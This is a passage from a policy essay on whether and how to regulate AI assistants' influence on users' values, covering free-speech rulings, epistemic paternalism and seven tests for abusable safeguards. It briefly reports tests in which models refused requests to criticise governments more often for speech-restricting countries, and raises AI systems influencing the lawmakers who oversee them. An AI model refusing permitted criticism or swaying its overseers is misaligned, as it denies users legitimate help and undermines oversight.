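Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* describes a May 2025 ruling in a case against the companion company Character.AI. The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The parties later settled, so the case produced no binding precedent.

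A right to receive AI output could block almost any rule about chatbots if courts read it broadly. *The Listener’s First Amendment* supports the right but argues that courts must limit it for this reason. EFF likewise accepts regulation tailored to a specific harm. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes restrictions on content and thinks lawmakers should not "scapegoat sycophancy", but favours making companies disclose paid content. Disclosure rules therefore seem easier to defend against free-speech objections than rules about what an assistant may say.

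The free speech argument has a serious gap, because the right to editorial control also protects a company that slants its assistant. A right to receive information does not obviously include a right to learn what the speaker left out. Free speech protections may keep the state from controlling people's values, but they leave most of the companies' power in place.

### Companies that already choose

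Value control would remain even if every safeguard were abolished, because developers already decide how their models handle moral questions, through written norms and training. One such decision can affect hundreds of millions of users. Those users can switch assistants, but they cannot vote out a developer's leadership or appeal its choices.

One government's restrictions can also spread through companies to users elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media enters AI training data and can influence models' answers about China. It also reports that in tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, models from four large American developers refused requests to criticise a government more than twice as often if the country restricted political speech. The companies may not have intended this, but it is still a reason for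 outside checks on their models, and those checks should be hard for a government to use for its own purposes.

### How a sensible rule could have blocked progress

Safeguards can be biased toward the status quo even when nobody has bad intentions. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Suppose AI assistants had existed in 1960, and a law had required them to follow medical authority and correct misinformation about health. The assistants would have told gay people that they were ill. A survey team might have reported growing doubt about the diagnosis as a worrying shift, and officials might have blamed manipulation by activists.

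A rule that names approved values, as China's does, runs this risk. So does a rule that lists suspect concepts, as the American order does, since some of those concepts may turn out to be right. A requirement to present the best opposing case would have worked better in 1960, because the diagnosis already had critics whom an assistant could have quoted. It would help less with a moral idea that nobody had yet put into words.

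### The defence of epistemic paternalism

Some philosophers think it can be right to interfere with people's reasoning in order to improve it. Goldman's *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) gives the example of rules of evidence in court. Judges often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. The jurors then know less but may be more likely to reach the correct verdict. Goldman concludes that controlling what people hear is sometimes justified, depending on factors such as the expertise of whoever controls it.

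Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) is a book-length defence of epistemic paternalism, which it describes as interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or understand. People tend to be overconfident, so they seldom accept such help voluntarily. Ahlstrom-Vij considers the interference justified only if the evidence indicates that it will leave everyone affected better off epistemically, or at least no worse off, and if it fits with other relevant reasons, such as moral ones.

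That standard is demanding. The forcing functions in the earlier experiment on meals helped people when the AI was wrong without lowering overall accuracy, but these results are averages, and some people may have done worse.

Bullock (2018) argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing For Your Own Good* that defenders of epistemic paternalism face a dilemma. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and faces the same objections. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why they should outweigh a person's freedom to think as they choose.

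Deferral weakens the defence further. Goldman judges interference by whether it leads people to the truth, and a court can sometimes check a verdict against later evidence. But there is no agreed truth about whether it is wrong to eat animals, so nobody can show that interference left people better informed on that question. The defence might justify helping people to check facts or spot a fallacy, but it gives little support for guiding their values.

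### Seven tests for abuse

The courtroom example works partly because its rules limit the judge too. They are public, they bind both sides, and a defendant can appeal. Supporters of safeguards can reply to the objection by demanding similar limits. A safeguard would be harder to abuse if it met these tests:

1. It judges how someone is influenced, not what they conclude.
2. It applies equally to all viewpoints.
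3. Users can opt out.
4. Its criteria are public.
5. People and companies affected by a decision can appeal to an independent body.
6. It expires unless someone renews it.
7. It keeps monitoring data away from anyone who could use the data politically.

By these standards, the American guidance does well on expiry and publication, but the order behind it fails on equal treatment because it singles out one ideology. China's companion rules make companies handle users' complaints, which helps users against a company but not against the officials who define core values.

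The table applies the tests to the safeguards discussed earlier, ordered from most to least easily abused. A notice counts as optional because people can ignore it. A dash means the safeguard does not depend on monitoring users. The order is a judgement based more on how far a safeguard lets someone push for particular conclusions than on how many tests it passes.

| Rank | Safeguard | Judges method | Treats views equally | Opt-out | Public criteria | Appeal | Expiry | Data kept from political use |
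|---:|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty to reduce harm to public debate | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Monitoring of usage records | No | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| 3 | Ban on manipulation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| 4 | Companies' own limits on persuasion | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | – |
| 5 | Notice of intent | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | – |
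| 6 | Assistants that make users reason | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| 7 | Rights of the mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | – |
| 8 | Rules for provider diversity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| 9 | Labels saying that a system is an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |

The objection applies most strongly to the duty to reduce harm to public debate in the EU's Digital Services Act. The duty is loosely worded and carries large fines, and the political body that enforces it could press companies over lawful speech. Collecting usage records does not change anyone's views, but a government could use the records to see where dissent is growing. The objection would be much weaker against a survey of volunteers run by a university that publishes only totals.

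The EU's ban on manipulation is less open to abuse than its broad wording suggests, because an authority has to show significant harm and defend its decision in court. The same requirement makes the ban weak against a slow change in values. This problem seems to be general, because catching a gradual, unintended shift takes discretion about what to measure and what counts as harm, and officials can misuse that discretion. AI labels leave officials almost no discretion, but they also do little to reduce persuasion.

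Notice of intent to persuade strikes a better balance because it roughly halved persuasion in one experiment and leaves people free to keep listening. Such notices become dangerous if a government requires them selectively. Russia has used compulsory "foreign agent" labels since 2012 to discredit critics and independent media. The duty to give notice should therefore apply equally to a ministry's chatbot and an opposition party's, and someone other than the ministry should enforce it.

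Provider diversity is also hard to turn into value control, as long as regulators choose which companies to act against by size rather than by opinion. It is probably the best protection against value control by companies, though it doesn't stop people from choosing a flattering assistant.

Almost none of these safeguards has an expiry date, and adding one would be an easy improvement. Lawmakers would then have to consider every few years whether the safeguard had helped. Over a long transition, though, the AI systems it was meant to restrain may have influenced the lawmakers deciding whether to renew it.

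### Where the reply fails

No procedure is neutral between all ways of thinking. For example, an assistant that always gives the best opposing case suits people who believe that values should be tested by argument, but people who think that scripture, elders or a community should settle certain questions may feel that it encourages disloyalty.

The interviews about the Christian girl considering an abortion show how easy this bias is to miss. When participants wanted ChatGPT to tell her what the Bible says, the method treated their answer as a rule with a deeper value behind it. A devout participant could reply that following the Bible was itself the value.

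*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American and Chinese approaches to regulating AI companions. In its account, American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let rational individuals decide how to use it, intervening only for extreme dangers such as suicide, while China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and belong to a web of relationships that the law should protect. The description of American law is too generous after the order on "woke AI", but the comparison shows that relying on individual choice also expresses a view about how people should live.

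Treating opposing views equally has a similar flaw, because someone must decide which questions are open. An assistant would mislead its users if it gave equal time to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism, and it would steer them toward one answer if it treated the morality of euthanasia as settled. Publishing the list of open questions and allowing appeals would let people criticize these decisions, but someone would still have to make them.

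The best defence of procedural safeguards is that they are easier to escape than rules about conclusions. A woman who hears the arguments against her faith can still decide to trust her elders, but if an assistant hides those arguments, she may never learn that she had a choice. This defence is incomplete, because hearing the arguments may change her in ways that she and her community would regret. Lawmakers who adopt such safeguards should admit that they favour open inquiry over other ways of forming beliefs. They should also let communities build assistants that work differently, as long as users know what they are using and can leave.
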